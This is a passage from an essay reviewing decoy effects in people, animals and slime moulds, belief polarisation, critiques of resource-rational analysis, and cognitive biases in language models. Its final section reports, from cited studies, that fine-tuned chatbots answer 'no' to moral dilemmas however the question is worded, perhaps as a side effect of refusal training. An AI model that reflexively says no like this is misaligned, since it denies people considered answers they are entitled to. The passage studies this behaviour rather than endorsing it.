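The target is now the better bet, although neither of the original beers has changed. The shopper has learned that the target beats the third beer on both attributes, while the competitor beats the third beer on only one.

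A shopper who also has a rough idea of each beer's total value can combine it with the rankings. Suppose her rough totals are 0.95 for the target and 1.05 for the competitor, and she averages these with the totals she infers from the rankings. Without the decoy, her estimates are 0.975 for the target and 1.025 for the competitor, so she buys the competitor. Adding the decoy raises her estimate for the target to 1.10 and leaves the competitor's unchanged, so she buys the target. If she knew the totals exactly, she should ignore the rankings, and the decoy would make no difference.

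If this is how decoys work, the effect comes from making good use of imprecise information, which every realistic agent has to do. The third option looks irrelevant only to someone who already knows what the other two are worth. But the example assumes that the decoy is a random product from the same market. If the shop chose a bad beer to make the target look good, the shopper will overestimate the target.

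The argument also doesn't easily explain Frederick and colleagues' findings. If it is right, people should rely more on rankings, and so show a stronger decoy effect, when their impressions are imprecise. Yet participants showed the effect with exact numbers and not with tastes or photographs. Perhaps impressions of taste are so imprecise that people can't tell which drink is worse. The effect would then be strongest when people can easily rank the options on each attribute but find it hard to weigh one attribute against another, as with the beers.

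### Bees and birds

In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) point out that if people need numbers to show the effect, it is surprising that animals show it at all. People also show a smaller effect when they judge the sizes of shapes. The paper distinguishes visual attributes that vary in quantity from those that vary in kind, so the effect may depend on whether people can easily put the options in order.

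In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) gave foraging animals a choice between two options, then added a less attractive third one. In both species, relative preference shifted towards the original option more similar to the new one, which violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. The jays also chose that option more often than they had when there were only two, which violated regularity.

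Armand (2026) recounts in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* that the honeybees had to trade off flower depth against nectar concentration. Armand's own experiment used flowers with no reward as decoys and found no decoy effect.

The evidence from hummingbirds is more detailed. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, trained 16 wild rufous hummingbirds to drink from a plate with 18 small wells. Coloured rings marked how much nectar each well held and how sweet it was. Every bird chose between two types of well in one treatment and three in the other. The researchers analysed the last 100 choices in each:

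| Type of well | Nectar | Sugar | Energy gain per second | Share of choices from two types | Share of choices from three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 microlitres | 40% | 82 joules | 41% | 28% |
| Competitor | 45 microlitres | 30% | 92 joules | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 microlitres | 35% | 60 joules | – | 17% |

If the decoy had taken visits from the other two in proportion, the target would have kept about 34 per cent and the competitor 49 per cent. The birds instead shifted towards the competitor, the opposite of the human effect. Seven birds broke regularity, but some only barely. One chose the competitor 61 times without the decoy and 62 times with it.

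Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have paid attention only to the amount of nectar, which varied much more than its sweetness. The decoy was most similar to the target in amount, so it may have taken visits mainly from the target. This would explain the overall shift, but not why some birds visited the competitor more often than before.

The same team ran a second experiment with more balanced options. Birds chose between 20 microlitres of 40 per cent sugar solution and 40 microlitres of 20 per cent. The decoy was a worse version of either the sweeter option (10 microlitres at 30 per cent) or the larger one (30 microlitres at 10 per cent). This time the birds responded to decoys much as people do, as Boyle (2003) reported in *Shopping on the Wing*.

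Bateson (2002) trained starlings to choose between a fixed number of food pellets and two options with varying numbers. Adding a third option did not violate regularity, but it changed how strongly the birds preferred their favourite to their second choice.

### An organism without neurons

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single large cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It creeps towards food and away from bright light, which damages it. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested pieces of well-fed and starved slime moulds with three concentrations of oatmeal, each in light or darkness. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* explains that the starved pieces were more likely to enter the light for richer food, and that a third option changed their choices.

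National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that slime moulds chose 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light equally often. Latty and Beekman then added 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark, which was worse than the 3 per cent option but, unlike the 5 per cent option, was not in the light. Few slime moulds chose it, but the 3 per cent oatmeal's share rose from half to about 80 per cent, while the 5 per cent oatmeal's share fell to about 20 per cent. The rise broke regularity as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

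Each part of the slime mould contracts and expands rhythmically, faster near food and more slowly in bright light, and also responds to the parts next to it. Together these movements push the cell in one direction, so no part has to calculate an overall score. Reid (2023) notes in *Thoughts from the forest floor* that researchers had usually explained irrational choice by brain regions or systems involving dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but neither can explain the slime mould's choices.

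Ant colonies suggest that an agent made of simple parts can avoid the decoy effect. *Temnothorax* ants choose a new nest collectively, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that in some situations their colonies do not violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found that decoys influenced single ants but not whole colonies. A colony can choose a nest even if most of its scouts visit only one, so few ants need to compare a good nest with a decoy. But a colony can explore and observe much more than a single ant can, so this result doesn't show that the single ant could have done better.

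### The same behaviour from different causes

Decoy effects in animals can have a different cause from those in people. People can read about a decoy, but animals usually have to learn about it by trying it, so an animal in the treatment with the decoy may eat worse and be hungrier when it chooses. If it then prefers a different food because it is hungrier, its choices are not inconsistent. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik found that decoy effects in starlings appeared when the birds' condition differed between treatments and disappeared when it did not.

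Hunger could also have affected the hummingbirds, which chose the poorest wells 17 per cent of the time. Hunger is a less likely explanation for the slime mould's choices, because Latty and Beekman controlled how well fed the pieces were.

Worms show the effect for another reason. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* reports that nematode worms preferred one smell to another by about two to one when the third option was a neutral liquid. When the researchers replaced the liquid with a third smell, only about 10 per cent of worms went to it, but the preference between the original two reversed. The study traces such reversals to single sensory neurons, in which the response to one smell alters the response to another. The third smell may therefore have changed how the worms sensed the original two, which would explain the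 reversal without any shortcut in comparing them.

Even an animal that gets as much food as possible can break the axiom. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that this can happen when the options available now help predict what will be available soon. For example, a poor option that is likely to remain could make it safer to pursue a good one that might disappear.

People, some animals and slime moulds all violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the same limit may not be the cause in each. The case for a shared cause would be stronger if the same change, such as making the options' attributes easier to combine, reduced the decoy effect in several species.

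### Shared limits and shared ancestors

Species can also share an error because they inherited it, and loss aversion in monkeys may be an example. In 2006, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported experiments in which capuchin monkeys traded tokens for pieces of apple. Two experimenters were each equally likely to give one piece or two. One showed the monkey a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys preferred the experimenter who sometimes added a piece.

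In another experiment, both experimenters always gave one piece, but one of them first showed two. The monkeys preferred the experimenter who showed only one. The researchers concluded that capuchins judge food against what they first see and dislike getting less, much as people do. The researchers suggested that humans and capuchins may have inherited this tendency from a common ancestor.

Alan Silberberg and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2008. Removing a piece of apple takes time, so the monkeys may have preferred whichever experimenter fed them sooner. The team's experiments with monkeys and people were consistent with this explanation. The capuchin results are therefore uncertain evidence of loss aversion.

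Even if capuchins are loss averse, this would not show that all realistic agents are loss averse, because the cause could be a brain feature that capuchins share with people. In that case, the experiments would show that loss aversion is older than human culture and that people don't need money or markets to learn it.

Common ancestry is a much weaker explanation for the decoy effect in slime moulds. Their last common ancestor with people lived over a billion years ago and had no neurons, so slime moulds and people cannot have both inherited the effect through a brain circuit. They could still share some older feature of how cells respond to their surroundings. Reid notes, for example, that slime moulds judge the lengths of two routes by their ratio, as people and many other animals do when judging quantities.

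People, animals and slime moulds plausibly all compare options because their information is imprecise, but imprecise information does not force every agent to show the decoy effect. A program that knew the prices and quality ratings, and had a fixed rule for combining them, would choose the same beer with or without the decoy. People's difficulty in combining two exact numbers is closer to a human limit than to one shared by all realistic agents, though other organisms may have similar difficulties.

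An observer can't tell which car people prefer without knowing which other cars were on offer. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 56 per cent preferred the competitor when there were two cars, but 66 per cent chose the target when there was also a decoy. The second result is better evidence of what people wanted if the decoy helped them judge the cars, but the first is better if the decoy only gave them an easy comparison. Softmax choice with fixed values cannot produce both results, so an observer who relied on it would have to treat one of these majorities as noise.

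## Belief polarisation: an error that limits may not explain

Belief polarisation occurs when people with opposing views see the same evidence and each side becomes more confident that it was right. Limited resources can explain why a planner stops searching too soon or an estimate stays too close to its anchor, but it is harder to see how they could make a belief move in the wrong direction.

In a 2020 commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's survey of resource-rational analysis, Eric Mandelbaum, Isabel Won, Steven Gross and Chaz Firestone argued that some errors of this kind have nothing to do with scarce resources. Evidence against a belief should weaken it at least slightly. Someone short of time or memory might lower their confidence too little, but should not end up more confident than before. They call such cases "anti-Bayesian" and give two examples, one about religious belief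 and one about how heavy objects feel.

### Believers who accepted the evidence

In 1975, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave high school students a fake news article reporting that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that their work was a fraud and that Jesus was not divinely born. Christians who dismissed the article did not change their beliefs, but those who accepted it became more confident that Jesus was the Son of God.

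In *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2018), Mandelbaum had already explained why such a case would matter. Every real system sometimes malfunctions, so an occasional error doesn't show that the mind has stopped approximating Bayes' rule. To show that, the error has to come from a system that is working as it should. He also distinguishes between failing to change a belief and changing it in the wrong direction. In experiments by Craig Anderson and others, people formed a theory about whether good firefighters take more risks or fewer, and kept it after seeing evidence for the opposite. A limited agent might do the same to save effort, but saving effort would not explain why Batson's believers became more confident.

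### How the same evidence can support opposite views

Whether evidence strengthens a belief depends on how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with how likely it would be if the belief were false. Bayes' rule can express this in terms of odds:

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

H is the belief and D is the evidence. The belief grows stronger if the first ratio on the right is above 1 and weaker if it is below 1. Two people who agree on this ratio must therefore move in the same direction, whatever they believed at first.

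*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that ideal reasoners can disagree about the ratio if they differ on a second question. Suppose Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite.

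Trust in a source can have the same effect. Suppose two people each give a claim a probability of 0.5, then hear from a source that may be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source is right 80 per cent of the time and an unreliable one only 20 per cent. The first person is 90 per cent sure the source is reliable. For her, the chance that it would assert the claim is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the claim is true, and 0.26 if it is false. The second person is only 10 per cent sure the source is reliable, which reverses the two figures. After the source asserts the claim, the first person's confidence rises to 0.74 and the second's falls to 0.26.

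The second person must think that the source is usually wrong, which is more than ordinary distrust. If an unreliable source just guessed, and so was right half the time, his confidence would rise slightly, to 0.53.

Jern and colleagues apply this reasoning to the best-known study of polarisation, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side reported becoming more confident in its own view.

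In one of Jern and colleagues' models, Alice is 80 per cent confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that most experts agree. She assumes that a study has a 90 per cent chance of getting the right answer if the experts are right. If they are wrong, their bias lowers this to 50 per cent. Two studies will then contradict each other 18 per cent of the time if the experts are right and 50 per cent of the time if they are wrong. When Alice sees two conflicting studies, she therefore becomes more confident that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they probably disagree with her, her confidence in deterrence rises to 88 per cent. Bob starts with the opposite views, and the same results lower his confidence from 20 to 12 per cent.

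Jern and colleagues claim only that the study can't rule out the possibility that the participants reasoned this way. The model doesn't explain why only people with strong opinions moved apart in some similar studies. But it refutes the older view that polarisation is always irrational.

### Why distrust does not explain Batson's result

Mandelbaum and his co-authors accept that people may dismiss unwelcome evidence because they distrust its source. But the believers in Batson's study who became more confident had accepted the article. The commentary also cites a cult that Leon Festinger and others described in 1956, whose members reportedly became more committed after the world failed to end on the date they had predicted. The members could see for themselves that the prediction had failed, so there was no source to distrust.

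Jern and colleagues model Batson's study without relying on distrust. They assume that people with a Christian worldview expect true believers to have their faith challenged. These people put the chance of a serious challenge at 60 per cent if Jesus was the Son of God and 40 per cent if he was not. People with a secular worldview put these chances at 1 per cent and 40 per cent. After such a challenge, someone who is 90 per cent sure of the Christian worldview becomes more confident that Jesus was the Son of God, moving from 82 to 87 per cent. Someone who is only 10 per cent sure of that worldview becomes less confident, moving from 18 to 14 per cent.

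The model works by leaving out most of what the article said. A believer who accepted the article learned that Christians face challenges, but also that letters said the people who wrote the New Testament knew their story was false. Such letters would be much more likely to exist if the story was false. A person could still avoid that conclusion, for example by deciding that the letters were genuine but that whoever wrote them had lied. The model does not include this possibility, and nothing in the study shows that the students thought of it.

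### Polarisation that people can see coming

People can sometimes predict how their own opinions will change, for example if they are about to spend time with people who share their views. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* that models like Jern and colleagues' can't explain this. An ideal agent's confidence today must equal the average of the levels of confidence it expects to have later:

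P(H) = expected value of P_later(H)

The person who trusted the source satisfies this rule. Before the source speaks, she thinks it is equally likely to assert or deny the claim, so her expected confidence afterwards is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5. If she expected to end up more confident, she should be more confident already. Similarly, if Alice knew in advance that her two death penalty studies would disagree, she should move to 88 per cent before reading either.

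Dorst nevertheless argues in *Rational Polarization* that predictable polarisation can be rational. The standard model assumes that a rational agent is always certain what it is rational to believe. Dorst drops this assumption but keeps the requirement that people should never expect new evidence to make their decisions worse. He then proves that predictable polarisation can be rational if, and only if, the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how a rational person should respond to it.

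For example, suppose someone looks for a flaw in a study she disagrees with. If she finds one, she knows to trust the study less. If she finds none, she can't tell whether the study is sound or she missed something, so her trust rises only a little. Her opinion may drift in a predictable direction if she checks studies she disagrees with more carefully than those she agrees with.

Every realistic agent will sometimes be unsure whether it has drawn the right conclusion, so this kind of polarisation could come from a shared limit. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby, 2022) also argues that polarisation need not involve irrational individuals, whether within a like-minded group or between opposing groups. But ambiguity seems a poor explanation for Batson's result, because it was fairly obvious which way the article should have moved anyone who accepted it.

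### How often evidence backfires

Batson's result may be unreliable. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, points out that only 12 Christians and eight non-believers accepted the article, that all of them came from one youth programme in New Jersey, and that nobody has meaningfully replicated the study. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues where evidence might have backfired, and found no case in which it did.

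The death penalty result is also fragile. According to Haydar, similar studies found polarisation when researchers asked people afterwards how their views had changed, as in the original study, but not when they measured opinions before and after. Some people may report a change to support their side.

Haydar also tries to explain how evidence against a belief could strengthen it in a limited agent. An agent that searches only part of its memory might favour evidence that was useful before. A believer could then accept the article but still think mainly of familiar reasons for faith when asked about Jesus. This could explain why the article had no effect. For faith to increase, the believer would probably also have to count some of the old reasons again as if they were new. Haydar concedes that scientists know little about how the mind selects evidence, so the explanation is hard to test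 for now.

Limited memory may even weaken polarisation. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment that Jern and colleagues had designed so that ideal reasoners would polarise. The 314 participants read about a patient with one of four diseases, two of one type and two of another, and saw a chart of how common each disease was. A test indicated the right disease 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time.

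In the polarising version, one test result pointed to a common disease of the more common type, and the other to a rare disease of the less common type. The first result is more likely to be correct, so someone's confidence in the more common type should rise from 65 to 83 per cent. Different participants saw different charts, so the same two results should have pushed them in opposite directions.

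In this version, 45 per cent of people became more confident, compared with 31 per cent when the results favoured neither type. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both versions, so people polarised much less than they should have. They came closer to the ideal when the evidence should have made them less confident.

Gelpí and colleagues compared the answers with a simulated reasoner that keeps only a few hypotheses in mind. It works as follows:

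1. Start with a small set of possible diseases, drawn according to how common each one is.
2. After each test result, give more weight to the diseases that make that result likely.
3. If too few plausible candidates remain, replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones.
4. Consider changing each candidate to another disease, and usually keep the change if it fits better.

A reasoner with two hypotheses matched people's answers better than one with 10 or 100, and better than the ideal reasoner. The two-hypothesis reasoner changed its beliefs too little on average. This fits Mandelbaum and his co-authors' claim that a limited agent should fall short of the ideal, at least in this task, but it leaves Batson's result unexplained.

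### The box that feels heavier alone

The second example in the commentary, the size-weight illusion, is much better established. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Large objects usually weigh more than small ones, so a person who combined that expectation with an uncertain sense of weight should judge the larger object heavier.

In 2019, Won and others found a more extreme version. They used three boxes of equal size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People said the heavy box felt heavier by itself than all three lifted together, although the three weigh 310 grams. Some researchers had offered Bayesian explanations of the ordinary illusion, but Mandelbaum and his co-authors argued that no sensible chain of reasoning could conclude that one box weighs more than a group that includes it.

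Lieder and Griffiths tried to provide such a chain in *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), their reply to the commentaries. In their model, a person estimates an object's volume and density separately, shifts each estimate towards the typical value for objects, and multiplies the two to get the weight.

We can simplify this by giving equal weight to observation and expectation. Suppose the person expects a volume of 2.5 boxes and a density of 120 grams per box:

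| What the person lifts | Estimated volume | Estimated density | Estimated weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy box alone | 1.75 boxes | 185 g per box | 324 g | 250 g |
| All three boxes | 2.75 boxes | 112 g per box | 307 g | 310 g |

The heavy box seems heavier alone because people make each estimate without considering the other. An agent that compared the two estimates would notice that they can't both be right.

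The result depends on what the person expects. If they expect a volume of two boxes and a density of 150 grams per box, the estimates are 300 grams for the heavy box and 317 for all three, so the illusion disappears. Both sets of expectations fall within the range that Lieder and Griffiths describe. It also seems odd to work out weight from volume and density when the person can feel it directly, although Lieder and Griffiths say that the model can produce similar results if it includes a rough sense of weight. The model therefore shows that the illusion is compatible with Bayesian estimation, but not that Bayesian estimation produces it.

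A perceptual illusion is weaker evidence about how people change their beliefs, because people can perceive something they don't believe. Mandelbaum notes in *Troubles with Bayesianism* that people who know two lines are the same length can still see one as longer. Someone who puts the boxes on a scale will probably believe the scale, even if the heavy box still feels heavier alone.

### Is any error compatible with the theory?

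Lieder and Griffiths could explain the illusion only by choosing suitable assumptions, which is the most common complaint from critics of resource-rational analysis. In another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's survey, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that the theory becomes empty if any feature of the brain counts as a limit, because whatever the brain does would then be the best that such a brain could do. For example, strengthening beliefs when they are under threat would be optimal for a brain built to do so.

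They thought a narrower version, restricted to limits on memory, information and computing power, explained little. People drive drunk or pose for selfies in dangerous places, though the risks are foreseeable and far outweigh the effort of thinking again. Parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. Scarce memory also doesn't explain why people can recognise hundreds of former schoolmates but forget a ten-digit passport number.

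Davis and Marcus also pointed out that training can overcome many ordinary limits on memory. In the method of loci, a person imagines placing each item along a familiar route and then recalls the items by mentally walking it. The brain's hardware is the same after training, so it can't have set the original limit. But training takes time, and most people may not need to memorise long lists often enough to make it worthwhile.

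Their third example was confirmation bias, which Lieder and Griffiths had listed among the errors that rational models explain well. The studies they cited defined it narrowly as the tendency to test what one's current theory predicts. This can be an excellent strategy. If the theory is that a switch always turns on a light, pressing the switch is a good test because a single failure would refute the theory.

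Psychologists usually use the term more broadly, for a tendency to look for, favour and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may remember every apparent oddity in the photographs and forget the explanations. Edwards (1996) found that people's prior beliefs affect how strong they judge an argument to be, and that the size and form of this bias depend on whether they hold the belief with emotional conviction.

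Part of the broader bias could still come from a shared limit. Checking takes time, and surprising results are more likely to be mistakes than expected ones are, so it makes sense to check surprising results more carefully. But limited time doesn't explain why someone would ignore a good explanation they have already heard. Davis and Marcus are right that a defence of the narrow habit does not extend to the broader bias.

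### A method or a claim about people

Dobromir Rahnev, another commentator, thought Lieder and Griffiths had blurred two ideas. One is a method for finding out how the mind works, in which researchers assume that people use their resources well. The other is the claim that people do use them well. Rahnev compared this to running. Almost everyone runs 1,000 metres at a slower pace than 60 metres, and a researcher needs to know how muscles tire to understand the difference, but that doesn't mean anyone runs at the ideal pace.

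He argued that the method cannot establish the claim, for three reasons. Researchers can adjust the limits until behaviour looks rational. Laboratory tasks are much simpler than everyday life, and people often do badly even at those. Nobody could calculate the best strategy, because that would require describing every environment that had shaped a person and their ancestors. He recommended testing any newly proposed limit on separate data.

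Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but doubts that it can tell people how they ought to think. One well-known argument for obeying the ordinary rules of probability is that someone who breaks them may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. It isn't obvious that such arguments still work when thinking takes time and effort. Colombo also asks how far a person can fall short of the best use of their resources before it counts as an error, since even a resource-rational person may have to choose strategies by rough rules.

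Lieder and Griffiths replied that they had never set out to prove that people are rational. They agreed with Rahnev that the theory's successes show only that its assumption is useful, and that people may be far from rational in some situations. They denied that researchers can invent limits freely, because each limit needs independent evidence or a test of its own. They also rejected Davis and Marcus's examples of serious mistakes. Deciding how long to think itself takes thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too hasty. Such a person only has to do well on average across the situations their mind is adapted to.

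They answered the point about memory similarly, saying that human memory may be better suited to the problems that mattered most to our ancestors, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, than to remembering passport numbers. In reply to Colombo, they wrote that the standard rests on expected utility, because a resource-rational mind gets as much as it can of what the person values. They added that any verdict should specify the person's goals, limits and environment.

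This is a good defence of the method, but it makes the theory less useful for deciding whether a particular error is idiosyncratic, because any mistake could result from a strategy that works well elsewhere. Someone who defends an error this way should have to say where the strategy works well and show that it does. Nobody seems to have done this for a tendency to become more confident after accepting contrary evidence.

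### Wishful thinking

Wishful thinking means believing something because it is pleasant to believe. Mandelbaum thinks a similar motive explains Batson's result. He proposes that people have a "psychological immune system" that protects their view of themselves as good and competent, especially when evidence threatens a belief they identify with. Cohen et al., in *When Beliefs Yield*, give the example of people who cling to the belief that the death penalty deters crime because it is part of being a conservative. Giving up the belief would mean losing a source of self-esteem.

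Limits alone don't explain such a bias. An agent with too little time or data will make more mistakes, but the shortage gives it no reason to err toward conclusions it would like to be true. A weather program with too few measurements may predict rain badly, but it has no preference for sunshine that would skew its forecasts.

A pleasant false belief may still serve some of a person's aims. Suppose a student thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing an exam when the evidence supports only 60 per cent. She may enjoy the weeks before the exam more, but also study less. If she cares enough about her peace of mind, she might even be better off with the belief. She would still be mistaken about her chances, and an observer who saw her studying so little might wrongly conclude that she didn't care about passing.

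Gelpí and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in a second experiment, with 1,206 people. Participants had to work out the cause of a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes. For half of them, one possible cause would have meant a 5 per cent increase in their taxes. The prospect of higher taxes made no detectable difference to how they changed their beliefs after seeing the test results, and models with a bias towards the preferred answer fitted the data worse than the model without one. But an imaginary tax may have been too weak a motive. Liberals and moderates were also more inclined from the start to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil, so motives may affect the beliefs people bring to a problem more than how they respond to new evidence.

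Haydar cites experiments in which small payments for correct answers made people's answers about politics less partisan. People may have given the more extreme answers only to support their side, without ever believing them. They may also have believed those answers, and the money gave them a reason to think about whether they were true. Only the second explanation would make the original answers wishful thinking.

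## Language models: limits of their own or errors learned from people

An error that people share with monkeys may come from a common ancestor. Language models share no ancestor with people and run on very different hardware. If they made the same errors as people, this could be a sign that the errors come from limits all realistic agents share. But language models learn from human writing, so they may have copied the errors instead.

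### How their limits differ from ours

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that three limits shape the human mind: people have little time to learn, a single brain with fixed processing power, and no way to copy what they learn into another brain. Other animals share these limits, but machines don't have to. A person gets less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Someone speaking without a break would need about 5,000 years to say that many words. Developers can also copy everything one model has learned into another.

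Griffiths expects agents with different limits to solve problems differently. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest people take around 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. They also set subgoals, such as finishing one side first, which an agent with enough computing power would not need.

Language models have limits of their own. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. To do more computation before it answers, it has to write more, using its earlier words as a record of intermediate steps. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length before answering.

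Each extra step in a solution adds a chance of error. If every step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a solution with 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that o1, an early reasoning model, could nearly always count how often three given words appeared in a paragraph of 150 to 400 words, but succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time with texts of 2,000 words or more. People also make slips in long, dull tasks, so this looks more like a shared limit than a peculiarity of language models.

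### The first comparisons

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 classic problems from psychology and found several human-like errors. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors seen in earlier models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT.

In 2024, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models on the combinations of probability estimates that Costello and Watts had used with people. Each combination should equal zero under probability theory, but the models' results deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied most for probabilities near 0.5, as people's do. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones.

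The study suggests that learning to predict the next word leads models to combine evidence with a prior, much as the Bayesian sampler does. But the first pattern is weak evidence for this, because a model that always answered 0.5 would show the same pattern in a more extreme form.

### Stored answers and copied habits

Training on human writing can distort comparisons between language models and people. The Linda problem and its solution appear in many books and articles, so a model that gets it right may only be repeating the textbook answer. The same text also records the choices of many people who show anchoring and loss aversion, so a model that gets a problem wrong may be copying them.

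Malek and colleagues tested whether language models rely on memorised answers by changing 97 well-known puzzles so that they became trivial. One original puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the trivial ones. They did better when the researchers put the same trivial problems in a new setting, such as football fans changing teams, so their poor results were partly due to having memorised the originals.

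Newer models still have this problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine current models were more accurate on real riddles than on plain questions that only sounded like riddles. All except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a clever interpretation in more than a third of the plain questions.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. It is hard to know whether these models reason better or have seen the tests more often. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text.

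A model can't answer new questions from memory, but it may still answer them using habits of judgement learned from people. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared how people and models judge whether someone has broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs. Some of the cases were too recent to be in the models' training data. The models' judgements still followed people's, even where people judged the new cases in unexpected ways. A model can apparently learn a general human tendency and apply it to a case it has never seen.

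In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested directly whether two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, copy people's choices. They told the models that two invented currencies had equal value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make these choices. Yet the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, and favoured Tanas when the researchers swapped the names.

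In another experiment, the models read a summary of one of three papers on loss aversion, then decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win $6 or lose various amounts. With no paper to read, GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times as much weight as gains. After it read a summary reporting that people give losses 1.96 times as much weight, its figure rose to 1.79, although the paper describes loss aversion as a bias. After a summary that put the human figure at 1.07, GPT-4o's figure was 1.04. Qwen 2.5 changed in the same direction, but much less. In a further test, an invented experiment on 43 people influenced the models about as much as one on 10,583.

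The researchers told the models to answer using only the information in the summary, which may explain some of this. The experiments also show what models copy from a prompt, which may differ from what they learn in training. Still, copying is a plausible explanation whenever a model shows a bias that psychologists have written about.

### Which stage of training carries the bias

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples how to follow instructions and answer questions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage carries the biases:

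1. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of examples that developers had used to fine-tune them.
2. They fine-tuned each model on each set, three times with different random settings.
3. They measured 32 biases in all 12 resulting models. Most of the questions came from a collection of 30,000 tests by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.
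4. They checked whether the models with the most similar biases shared a pretrained model or a set of examples.

Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by fine-tuning scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. But 0.10 is a low score, so pretraining left much of the variation unexplained.

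The result also doesn't show that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in network design as well as training text, and either difference could produce a pattern that survives fine-tuning. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the same network on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

Other biases seem to start with fine-tuning. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question.

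404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version with only pretraining had neither. Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, also had neither. The tendency to answer "no" is therefore unlikely to be copied from people's responses to such dilemmas. It may be a side effect of training chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

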